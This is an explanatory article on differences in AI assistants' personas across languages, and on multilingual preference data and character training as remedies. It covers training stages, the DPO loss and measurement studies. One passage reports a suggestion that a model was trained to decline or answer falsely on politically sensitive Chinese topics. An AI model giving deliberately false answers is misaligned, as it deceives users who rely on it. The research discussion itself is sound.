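# Multilingual preference data and character training as remedies for differences in an AI assistant's persona between languages

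## How training gives an assistant its persona

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, which its developer has trained to answer requests in conversation. An assistant has its own manner, which may be cautious or blunt, formal or chatty, and it tends to lean a certain way on questions about family duties or religion. The assistant persona is the stable part of this behavior, meaning the manner, traits and expressed values the model shows when it answers as itself. A user persona is a description of the person asking, which somebody puts into the prompt.

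An assistant's persona can change with the language of the conversation. When the request is otherwise the same, this difference is a cross-lingual persona gap. Two obvious ways to try to narrow it are to add preference data, which consists of pairs of answers labeled to show which is better, in many languages, and to carry out character training, which targets the persona directly, in more than one language. Both come late in training, and what they can achieve depends on what the model learned in earlier stages.

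### Pretraining

Training begins with a very large body of text, including web pages, books, forum threads and computer code. The model learns to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Trillions of these predictions produce a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of responding to people.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting the next line of a story or a forum quarrel well requires some model of the people in it. On their account, a base model can simulate many personas, real and fictional, and the later training stages (together called post-training) select and refine one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reasons from the same idea that if post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of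 many speakers, the assistant's values come from whatever those fragments contained.

Most of the pretraining text is in English. Developers rarely publish the language shares of this text, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them by having each model generate 100,000 random sequences of 1,000 tokens and running a language identifier over the output. For comparison, they sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

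| Estimated share of text (%) | English | Chinese | Spanish | Russian | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

These estimates are inferred from small models in each family, not counted from the training data. They are probably close, because for Llama 2, whose developer published the shares, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published one. *UberWeb* (2026) similarly estimates that multilingual data makes up 8% of the training data for Llama 3.2 and 12% for SmolLM3, a small open model. English makes up a smaller share of the web than of these models' training data, so much of the imbalance comes from how the data was filtered and selected.

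### Instruction tuning

A base model given the question "How do I renew my passport?" may well continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers so that it learns to produce similar answers.

Every such example is also a sample of how the assistant talks, and models generalise from it surprisingly widely. Data can therefore alter the assistant's persona even if nobody wrote it to describe the assistant. Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it went on to state that the United States has 38 states. Their explanation is that the training made a nineteenth-century speaker the likeliest source of the answers. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were trained only on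 third-person stories about human characters, the assistant took on traits of those characters. Some were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees after an unrelated trigger, which are hard to explain if training only selects among coherent personas the model already has.

The examples, too, are mostly English. Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, call instruction-tuning datasets "overwhelmingly English-centric" and offer about 503,000 examples in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian as an alternative. The English is also largely American. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compares American and British variants of the same words in public training data. The American forms are more common in all six pretraining corpora and all 21 post-training datasets audited, and they make up about 76% of the matched forms across the post-training datasets.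 Spelling is a weak proxy for values, but it gives some idea of which English speakers the assistant has been imitating.

### Preference pairs and reward models

For many requests, judging which of two answers is better is easier than writing the ideal one. Suppose a user writes that her brother forgot her birthday and asks whether to bring it up. One answer suggests mentioning it lightly, and the other sets out a five-step procedure for resolving conflict. A human or another language model judges the first answer to be better. The request, the two answers and the judgment make up one preference pair. Preference training uses many thousands of these pairs to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

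The pair does not record why the judge chose one answer over the other. The judge may have liked the warmth of the first answer, or only its brevity, and a judge raised with other ideas about brothers might have chosen differently. The recorded choices are also noisy. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent scoring model over five open preference datasets. In four of them, it agreed with the recorded choice only 70 to 80% of the time, though some of the disagreement may be the scoring model's error.

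English is the most common language here too, though its lead varies. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that French makes up 1.5% of LMSYS Chat-1M, a large open collection of conversations with chatbots. Newer sets are more mixed. *mR3* (2025) reports that a release of 140,000 votes from the Chatbot Arena website is 52% English and 10% Polish, the next most common language, and that HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 human-marked pairs in 13 languages. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) described good preference data for many other languages as virtually non-existent.

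The older way to use the pairs has two steps. First the developer trains a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a score. Write s(c) for the score of the chosen answer and s(r) for that of the rejected one. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

probability that a judge prefers c to r = σ( s(c) − s(r) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a large lead gives nearly one. Training sets the scores so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. In the second step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of human judges, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from where it started, partly because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it has seen.

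### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They showed that the ideal outcome of the second step ties an answer's score to a simple quantity: how much more probable the answer has become than it was before preference training. One further term depends only on the request. It is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, therefore trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For one pair the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

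loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ) − log( π(r|x) / π₀(r|x) ) ] )

Here x is the request, c the chosen answer and r the rejected one. π(c|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to c given x. π₀ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before preference training began. Each fraction compares the two models' probabilities for an answer, and its natural logarithm, the log-ratio, is positive if the answer has become more probable and negative if it has become less probable. The developer sets β, which controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference, and σ is the function given above. The full loss is the average over all pairs.

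*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.1 for persona work. Before the first step, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If, some steps later, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +0.5, it is about 1.65 times as probable as before. If the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −0.5, the difference between the two is 1.0. Multiplying by β gives 0.1, σ(0.1) is about 0.525, and the loss is about 0.644, a small fall for a visible change in behaviour. The log-ratios would have to reach +5 and −5 to bring the loss down to about 0.313, so a low β lets the model move far from the reference.

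The DPO loss falls whenever the chosen answer c gains probability relative to the rejected answer r. The formula has no term for quality, so DPO teaches the model any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, whether or not anyone intended it.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well style alone predicts the chosen answer under a popular shortcut, in which a larger model writes every chosen answer and a smaller one writes every rejected answer. If a stylistic feature appears in the two models' answers at rates p and q, guessing the chosen answer from that feature alone succeeds with probability ½ + ½|p − q|. With bullet points in 80% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's, the guess is right 75% of the time, however large the dataset. In one of the paper's model pairs, the chosen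 answer was longer about 82% of the time, against 55% in a dataset drawn from many models. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only formatting, such as bold type and hash signs, scored 83% and 100% at telling chosen from rejected answers for two pairs of models, where chance is 50%.

These experiments measured only answer quality. A small model gained 4.8 points on average over four benchmarks from the many-model data and lost 0.1 from the single-pair data. Curci and colleagues blamed the stylistic features for the difference, but this is an inference because they did not remove those features and retrain. The inference is plausible, since drawing answers from more models, with no other judge, raised the average score of three of the four models they tried.

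Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that collecting more pairs of the same kind does not remove the misleading correlation, because the correlation is a property of the source and more data reproduces it. Adding ties does help. These are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted feature, with each version marked as the winner half the time.

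In multilingual preference data, what distinguishes preferred from rejected answers can be whether they were translated. Dang and colleagues built pairs in which one answer was machine-translated from English and the other was written by a model directly in the target language. The translated answer ranked lower 91% of the time. They wanted the model to learn this difference so that it would avoid unnatural wording. But if a team translated its in-character answers and marked them as preferred over plain answers written directly in the language, it could teach the model stilted wording along with the character.

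### Training on the model's own answers

DPO normally uses a fixed set of answers, which other models or people may have written. On-policy training uses answers the model itself has just produced. The model writes several replies to a request, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The next round starts from the updated model. This takes more computation, because the developer has to generate text and run the reward model throughout training. But the answers being compared all come from the same model, which removes the differences between authors that a fixed set can introduce. The reward model's biases remain. If it scores Turkish poorly, or gives higher scores to long answers in every language, the assistant will learn from that too.

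### Character training

Instruction tuning and preference training shape an assistant's persona even when developers don't intend them to. Character training shapes it deliberately, usually from a written description of traits and values called a constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes Claude 3 as the company's first model to have character training. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, including a willingness to consider many perspectives while still disagreeing with views that seem unethical or mistaken. Claude generated user messages relevant to a given trait, wrote several replies to each with the traits in view, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic then trained a preference model (also called a reward model) on those rankings. No human judged the individual replies, though researchers closely checked how each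 trait changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic did not report which languages the messages were in. Maiya and colleagues later released the first open version of such a method, which uses DPO to train on pairs of in-character and plain answers.

### Four premises behind the remedies

The case for multilingual preference data and multilingual character training depends on four premises. If any one of them is false, there is little reason to use these remedies.

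1. The gap is real, and part of it is unwanted. Measurements in 2026 did find the same assistant expressing different values in different languages. Some variation is harmless, however. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends while remaining one persona, and a more formal register in Japanese may be no more than that. A persona can also wander within a single language: *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes Llama 3.3 70B drifting from its usual character in a long exchange with a simulated user in distress.

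2. The gap comes from training data that a developer can change. The experiments on stories and bird names make it likely that post-training data can move a persona. They do not establish that differences between languages arise there. If the differences come from pretraining, a late correction may reach only so far. Takase and Honda found that models' scores on Japanese cultural knowledge rose with the logarithm of the computing effort spent on Japanese text, and that adding the Japanese later was no cheaper than including it from the start. That is a result about knowledge, and persona may well be easier to shift.

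3. Persona responds to multilingual data as instruction following does. Nearly all the encouraging results concern the quality of answers. Baiamonte and colleagues, for instance, got better scores outside English from their five-language data than from the English originals, on tests of comprehension, knowledge, safety and the like. None of those tests asks whether the assistant has the same character in Italian as in English.

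4. Such data can be had at acceptable quality and cost. Compar:IA, a public website run by the French government, collected over 250,000 preference votes in about sixteen months from unpaid visitors, on conversations that were 89% French. Few languages have a ministry behind such an effort, and the licence bars anyone from training on the answers that proprietary models wrote. Baiamonte and colleagues met the same obstacle when they looked for instruction data that companies could freely use: they had to reject 45 of 59 candidate datasets over licences or the origin of the text.

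## What a cross-lingual persona gap is and how it has been measured

When a user asks an assistant in English and in Korean whether to lend money to a cousin, the English answer might focus on the financial risk and the Korean answer on the cousin's feelings. This difference may be a cross-lingual persona gap, or it may be chance, because a model will often give two somewhat different answers to the same question in English. A persona is the stable part of a model's behavior, so a gap has to appear in averages over many requests or many tries and be larger than the variation within each language.

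Write T(y) for a score of one trait in an answer y, such as its warmth. The gap on that trait between languages A and B is then

gap = average of T(y) over answers in A − average of T(y) over answers in B

where the requests are the same in both languages and the score means the same thing in both. Neither condition is easy to meet. Translation can change a request, and people who write to an assistant in Hindi may want different things from those who write in English. The judge that assigns the scores, nowadays usually another language model, may also read one language better than the other.

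### Accuracy, user personas and fluency

Models usually answer factual questions more accurately in English than in Swahili, but this can happen without any difference in persona. Persona can also differ between languages in which a model is equally accurate. As Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, equal accuracy in two languages does not imply equal answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in each language but never misses the same question in both. It is then right in both languages on only 20 questions, and its answers disagree on the other 80. A model that gives the same wrong answer to each question in every language has an accuracy of zero but is perfectly consistent. Many questions that reveal a persona, such as how frankly to criticize a friend's poem,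 have no answer key, so accuracy cannot be computed for them.

Resck and colleagues gave three open models multiple-choice questions about everyday culture in eight languages. They treated each language as a rater and measured agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa, a standard statistic:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 0 means the answers agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means they all agree. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.31, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.41 and Gemma 2 27B scored 0.58. In all three models, answers in English, Chinese and Spanish agreed with one another more than answers in the five languages with less web text did. The questions concern cultural knowledge, not the assistant's manner or values, so the scores are only indirect evidence about persona.

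Resck and colleagues are most interested in a failure involving the user persona, in which the language of the conversation overrides what the prompt said about the user. For example, a model told that the user is British answers a question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. Consistency would not be enough to fix this, because a model that gives a Mexican user the typically American answer in every language still ignores the user persona. A cross-lingual persona gap, by contrast, concerns the assistant itself and can appear when the prompt contains nothing about the user.

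Poor fluency can also look like a change of character, since clumsy phrasing can seem cold. Comparing languages that the model writes well helps separate the two. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish, using 12 prompts and three runs of each. When a prompt contained an ambiguous reference, the German answers left the meaning open in all three runs, while the Spanish answers used one meaning without comment. French answers averaged 266 words and German ones 205, though German often uses one compound word where French uses several words. Lists appeared in 75% of French answers and 64% of German ones, a difference of four answers out of 36. With so few prompts and a single expert rater, this is weak evidence about any particular language, but it does show that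 fluent answers to the same prompt can differ in manner.

### Values in Claude's conversations

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) is a far larger measurement. It builds on *Values in the Wild* (2025), which identified 3,307 distinct values in Claude's answers, such as helpfulness and transparency. Human reviewers found that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. For the new study, researchers grouped similar values by hand until 339 remained.

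They then sampled 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which the user gave Claude a subjective task. The sample was split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. A Claude model read every conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's answers. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026 and the labeling model was Sonnet 4.6.

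Comparing 339 values one at a time across 20 languages would be unmanageable, so the researchers looked for values that tend to occur together. Answers labeled "warm" are often labeled "encouraging" too, and less often "rigorous", so a single number can place a conversation on an axis from warmth to rigor. They kept four such axes.

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages at the extremes |
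|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation, respect for preferences / responsible guidance, harm reduction | most deference in Arabic, most caution in English |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | positive framing, encouragement / accuracy, transparency | most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, most rigor in English and Russian |
| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
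| Candor vs. Execution | honesty, transparency / results orientation, optimization | candor in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

The languages differed most on Warmth vs. Rigor and on Candor vs. Execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humor and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Claude's lean toward candor in Dutch came from answers in which it admitted its errors.

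Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the statistical controls, according to The Decoder. If all 339 values varied independently and by equal amounts, any four axes would capture only about 1.2%, so the groupings are real. But the axes miss the other 85% of the variation, so two languages that match on all four could still differ in other ways.

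The analysis controlled for task, topic and the values the user expressed. Without these controls, a warm average in Hindi might mean only that Hindi speakers bring more personal troubles to Claude. However, the controls can only be as fine as the labels, so a student's first business plan and a consultant's twentieth may count as the same task and topic. The controls may also remove too much, because users tend to answer warmth with warmth, and some of what the analysis attributes to the user may be a response to Claude.

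Anthropic measures these differences in standard deviations, the typical spread of single conversations along an axis. Opus 4.7 leans furthest of the models, at 0.24 standard deviations toward caution, while Sonnet 4.6 leans 0.14 toward deference. If positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation will be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. For languages, the article's text gives the order along each axis but not the distances.

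In Anthropic's best-known example, two people ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and may come away with different impressions of its quality because Claude framed its assessment differently. The example illustrates the averages, and Anthropic did not test an actual plan. If the shifts between languages are about as large as those between models, many such pairs of users would notice no difference, and some would find the Russian answer warmer.

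The labeling is the weakest part of the study. Sonnet 4.6, which did the labeling, was also one of the three models studied, and a model that writes more warmly in Hindi may also read Hindi as warmer. Hindi has honorific forms that English lacks, and a labeler could mark as warmth what a Hindi speaker would see as ordinary courtesy. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and also tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Claude's original behavior is the same in every translation of a conversation, so any difference in labels must come from the labeler or the translation. Anthropic did not rule out some remaining language bias after these tests. It notes that the three models' profiles match what its staff and users say about them, but this supports the comparison between models more than the comparison between languages.

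### The same question in several languages

The surest way to keep a request the same across languages is to write it once and translate it. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) translated 600 questions from an English-language forum about interpersonal problems, such as how to ask a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced, into 12 languages and gave them to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model had to give free-form advice and choose one of three courses: confrontation (raising the issue directly with the person or an authority), disengagement (reducing contact or waiting), or redirection (a less direct route, such as mediation or a change of channel).

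The models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in English and an average of 28.8% of the time in the other languages. Redirection rose from 52.0% to 57.6%, while disengagement barely changed. The difference is about one question in nineteen, which is small for any one user but consistent with a somewhat less confrontational assistant outside English. Advice about a difficult relative is also closer to a model's expressed values than answers on a knowledge test are.

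Won and Hu also tried a common shortcut: asking in English and telling the model that it is a native speaker of, say, Korean. Under this instruction the models chose confrontation 32.3% of the time, which reproduced only about a third of the shift. In free-form advice, answers written in the language itself were more concrete and paid more attention to the other person's feelings, while answers prompted with the shortcut used more positive and friendly words. A developer who asks an assistant in English to play a Korean is therefore not measuring the persona it shows in Korean.

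Translation is the main worry. The researchers used a small translation model, and after translation back into English, the Japanese questions resembled the originals less than the Spanish ones did (0.876 against 0.976 on a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match). When they kept only the closest translations, the contrast between the real and imitated languages kept its direction in all 12 languages. That check addresses this worry for the shortcut, but it does not show that the 5.3-point difference from English would be the same with perfect translations.

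The Swiss government publishes official explanations of every referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave leading models the short versions of these texts for 48 federal votes and told them to answer only yes or no. Barmettler measured consistency as the share of votes on which a model gave the same answer in every language, leaving out refusals.

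| Model | Same answer in all languages | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
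| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Unlike kappa, these percentages are not corrected for chance. Grok votes no on nearly everything, so its answers in the four languages would all match on about 61% of votes even if they were independent. This makes its 83.3% agreement less impressive than it seems. For GPT-5.4, which splits its votes almost evenly, chance agreement would be about 13%.

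GPT-5.4's near-perfect score could also come from memorized vote results. Its answers matched the actual result on 97.9% of the votes, and the results were in the news. A model that has memorized a result can give the same answer in four languages without having a stable political outlook in any of them. Barmettler compared votes held before and after the models' release dates and found no significant drop in agreement with the result, but there were few later votes to compare.

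Mistral, at the bottom of the table, goes from 17% yes in German to 82% in Romansh, partly because the rates exclude refusals. It declined to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. If those counted as no, its yes rate in Romansh would fall to about 48%, still well above the German rate. Refusal rates can also depend on the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the table omits, refused 98% of the short questions in German and 54% in Romansh. A study that drops refusals can miss part of the gap, since an assistant that discusses politics in one language and declines to in another has a different persona in each.

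Barmettler found no sign that a model asked in French answers more like a French-speaking Swiss. The votes on which the models' French and German answers diverged were not the ones that divided French- and German-speaking cantons, although 48 votes are too few to exclude a modest link. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) had similarly found, using opinion surveys, that prompting a model in a language did not necessarily bring its answers closest to the opinions of the people who mainly speak it. So a persona gap is not necessarily a cultural adaptation, and whether such adaptation would be desirable is a separate question.

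### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

These studies all evaluate what the model writes. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) instead examined the computation inside the model. As a model reads and writes, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and directions in that space sometimes correspond to traits. The Assistant Axis is the direction that separates a model answering as itself from the same model playing a role. Earlier work had extracted this axis only in English. Yoo and colleagues did so in 31 languages, using Qwen3-32B, an open model from China.

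1. They wrote 30 role instructions (soldier, shaman, parent and so on) and 50 questions, such as how to maintain friendships, in each language. GPT-5.6 Sol did the translating.
2. Qwen answered the questions in each role. A second model rated from 0 to 3 how fully each answer stayed in the role, and the researchers kept only answers rated 3.
3. They averaged the activations over the answers for each role k, which gave one vector r(k) per role.
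4. Qwen answered the same questions with no role at all, and averaging those activations gave the default vector d.

The axis for that language is the difference

a = d − average of r(k) over all roles

The cosine similarity between two axes is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The axes from two separate runs in English had a similarity of 0.969. Similarity between English and the other 30 languages averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

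Sampling noise explains very little of this. Two separate runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886. If the true English and Swahili axes were identical, noise of that size would lower their measured similarity only to about 0.93.

The differences from English are smaller in languages with more text on the web, which Yoo and colleagues estimated from each language's share of Common Crawl. Similarity to English averaged 0.846 for languages with more than 1% of its pages, 0.777 for those with 0.1 to 1%, and 0.577 for those with less. The rank correlation between share and similarity was 0.774, where 1 would mean that both order the languages identically. The axis was also longer in languages with more text (0.904), meaning that the default answers and the role-played ones lay further apart. The default answers in those languages also lay closer to the assistant end of the English axis (0.831).

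The same three trends appeared in Gemma 2 27B, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.86, and more weakly in Llama 3.3 70B, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.66.

### Is it only weaker role-play?

The axis is the difference between two averages, so a change in either one will move it. Suppose Qwen had the same assistant persona in Swahili as in English but was bad at playing a Swahili-speaking soldier. Its role-played answers would resemble its default ones, so the axis would shrink and its direction would become less reliable. These results would look much like those that Yoo and colleagues obtained. Qwen does role-play less well in languages with less text. It stayed fully in the role in 82% of answers in the languages with the most text, 68% in the middle group and 38% in the group with the least.

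One check drops the judge and uses every role-played answer, good or bad. The correlations hardly change, at 0.774 for similarity and 0.908 for length. This answers the objection that the axes for Swahili or Burmese are based on too few responses, but it doesn't address the quality of the role-play, because it includes the failed attempts.

Another check compares only the default vectors, without role-play, so bad acting cannot explain its result. Here too, similarity to the English default vector rises with a language's share of the web, with a correlation of 0.865, even when every answer is cut to its first 96 tokens. But a default vector reflects everything about answering in a language, including its vocabulary and grammar. Subtracting the role-played answers was meant to cancel those out and leave the persona, so without that step the check cannot show that the languages differ in persona.

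Some of the gradient in direction may also come from the way the model splits text. Models break text in languages that were rare in training into more, smaller tokens, and an average over many fragments may carry less meaning than an average over whole words. The number of tokens per character was more strongly correlated with similarity to English (−0.875) than web share was. When Yoo and colleagues put tokens per character and web share into one regression, each still made a difference.

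Chinese is the best evidence against the role-play explanation. It is among the languages with the most web text, yet its axis has a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one, the lowest of any language in its group. The axes of the other non-English languages resemble one another much more than they resemble the Chinese axis. The Chinese axis is also the longest of all 31, at 28.25 against 23.17 for English, whereas weak role-play should have made it short. Qwen evidently keeps its default manner and its roles well apart in Chinese, but along a different direction than in English.

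The role-play explanation may account for much of the Swahili result, but it accounts for almost none of the Chinese one. The high-resource European languages fall in between. Qwen plays roles well in them, and their axes are close to the English one but don't match it. The researchers did not check whether the model answers everyday questions more warmly, bluntly or cautiously in languages with a low similarity, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary user would experience the difference. It concerns how the model represents its persona, and its link to Anthropic's finding about Hindi and Russian is still a guess.

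### Pretraining or post-training

A gap could enter in pretraining because web text differs between languages. Applying the account of Marks and colleagues, Yoo and colleagues suggest that if texts about helpful experts or about AI differ between Hindi and English, a base model may learn a different assistant for each language before anyone trains it to answer questions. Anthropic similarly suggests that a model that knows a language mainly from professional writing might express the values of that writing when it uses the language.

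If this is right, the gap should already exist in the base model. Because a base model has no settled assistant persona, researchers can test this by giving it the opening of a conversation between a user and an AI in several languages and scoring how it continues. The gap should also change when a developer alters the pretraining text in one language and keeps all later training the same.

Post-training could also produce the gap, because most instruction and preference data is in English and may shape the assistant thoroughly in English but only partly in other languages. Anthropic also suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data. If this explanation is right, a base model's persona should differ little between languages, and the gap should widen during post-training as the English persona changes more than the others. Two assistants built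 from the same base model with different post-training data should also have different gaps.

Neither study can establish which account is right, because both examined finished models. The correlation with Common Crawl could reflect a shortage of either pretraining or post-training data, since languages that are rare on the web are usually rare in post-training data too. Yoo and colleagues had no access to Qwen's training data, and they say that the correlation does not establish a cause.

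Chinese breaks the pattern, but it doesn't help separate the effects of pretraining text and later training, because the same company chose both. Yoo and colleagues point out that Qwen's developer is Chinese, so Chinese probably makes up a larger share of its training text than of Common Crawl, which could explain why the Chinese persona is so distinct. They also suggest that training Qwen models to decline or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese may have added an element of rule-following to the Chinese persona. They support this with a method that finds the words a direction makes the model more likely to say. For Chinese, one of the top words is "adherence", but the others near it include unrelated erotic vocabulary, so this is weak evidence.

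The amount of web text in a language only partly accounts for Claude's results. It broadly fits the results on Warmth vs. Rigor, where Claude shows the most rigor in English and Russian, which have a great deal of web text, and the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, which have much less. But it doesn't explain why Dutch and Indonesian are at opposite extremes of Candor vs. Execution, since each makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl. The kind of text, or the conversational habits of each language's speakers, probably matters as well.

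Barmettler thinks pretraining plausibly explains why some models change their votes between languages, and names preference training as the leading candidate for explaining the political position that models from different countries share. This division is reasonable, but the experiment included no base models to test it. Resck and colleagues read out the answers forming in the intermediate layers of their three models and saw them shift toward the stereotypical culture of the prompt's language as the models settled on a final answer. This shows when the shift happens within a single answer, but not which stage of training caused it.

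An experiment that trains several models and changes the mix of languages in only one stage would settle the matter. Doing this for pretraining means paying for a new base model each time. Post-training is much cheaper to repeat, and a developer can start from the same base model every time, so any difference between the resulting assistants must come from the post-training data.

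## How much a small share of multilingual training data achieves

Adding a few examples in other languages to an English instruction-tuning set is one of the easiest changes a developer can make to post-training. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, found that about 40 such examples noticeably improved a model's answers in eleven languages. The claim that a little multilingual data has a large effect comes largely from this paper, which measured how well the model followed instructions but did not evaluate the assistant persona.

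### Forty examples out of 4,640

The English training set had 4,640 requests with good answers. Of these, 1,000 came from LIMA, a small and carefully chosen collection, and 3,640 from OpenAssistant, for which crowdworkers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. Shaham and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the whole set into 11 more languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Estonian and Swahili. They trained PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on text in hundreds of languages.

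To score a model in Finnish, for example, the researchers first trained a comparison model on the full set in Finnish. Both models then answered the same 617 Finnish instructions. A larger PaLM 2 model picked the better answer in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. An answer won if it was picked both times; otherwise the pair counted as a tie.

score = 100% × (wins + ½ × ties) / 617

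A score of 50% means the model does as well in Finnish as one tuned entirely in Finnish, and 0% means it loses every comparison. The judge agreed with native speakers 75 to 79.5% of the time in the four languages the researchers checked, while the speakers agreed with each other 79 to 85% of the time.

Tuning a model in one language also helped it in the others. Of the 12 models tuned in a single language, the English one had the best average across languages, and even the weakest, tuned in Hindi, scored above 30% in nine of the other eleven. The researchers then replaced 1% of the English examples with examples spread over the 11 other languages, fewer than four per language. Replacing 1% produced most of the available gain, while larger shares added less and made the English answers worse. A model tuned on equal parts of all 12 languages still matched or beat the single-language models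 in eight of them, though it had only a twelfth as many examples in each language.

Answers also improved in languages absent from the tuning data. When that data contained only English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili, a 1% share of non-English examples improved answers in Czech, Hebrew, Hindi and three other languages. In another test, the researchers divided a fixed number of examples among one to six languages. The average score in the absent languages rose as each of the first few languages was added, reached nearly 50% with four, and then leveled off.

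How closely the languages were related made little difference. Among seven Slavic languages, neither a shared alphabet nor mutual intelligibility predicted whether tuning in one language would help with another. A language's share of the pretraining text correlated only weakly (0.22) with how much tuning in that language helped with the others.

### Answering in the user's language

PaLM 2 rarely replied in the wrong language, even when it had been tuned in a different language from that of the request. Shaham and colleagues checked 240 such answers by hand, and 239 were in the language of the request. By contrast, much of what models trained mostly on English gain from multilingual examples is learning to reply in the language of the request.

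Chen, Ji and colleagues had shown this a few months earlier in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2023). They machine-translated Alpaca, a set of 52,000 requests and answers generated by a language model, into eight languages. They compared models tuned on the English version with models tuned on an equally large random sample from all nine languages. A judge gave each answer one to three points, or zero if it was in the wrong language. The English-tuned models did tolerably in Spanish and French and very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, while the models tuned on the mixed sample worked in all five. Dropping the zero-point rule raised the English-tuned models' scores far more than the others', so many of their failures were acceptable answers in the wrong language.

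About eight-ninths of that sample was not English, so the experiment supports mixing languages but does not test a very small share of non-English data. The result also depended on the training method. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, some form of multilingual tuning matched or beat single-language tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers updated all the weights of BLOOM, a multilingual model, single-language tuning was generally better for the largest version they tried.

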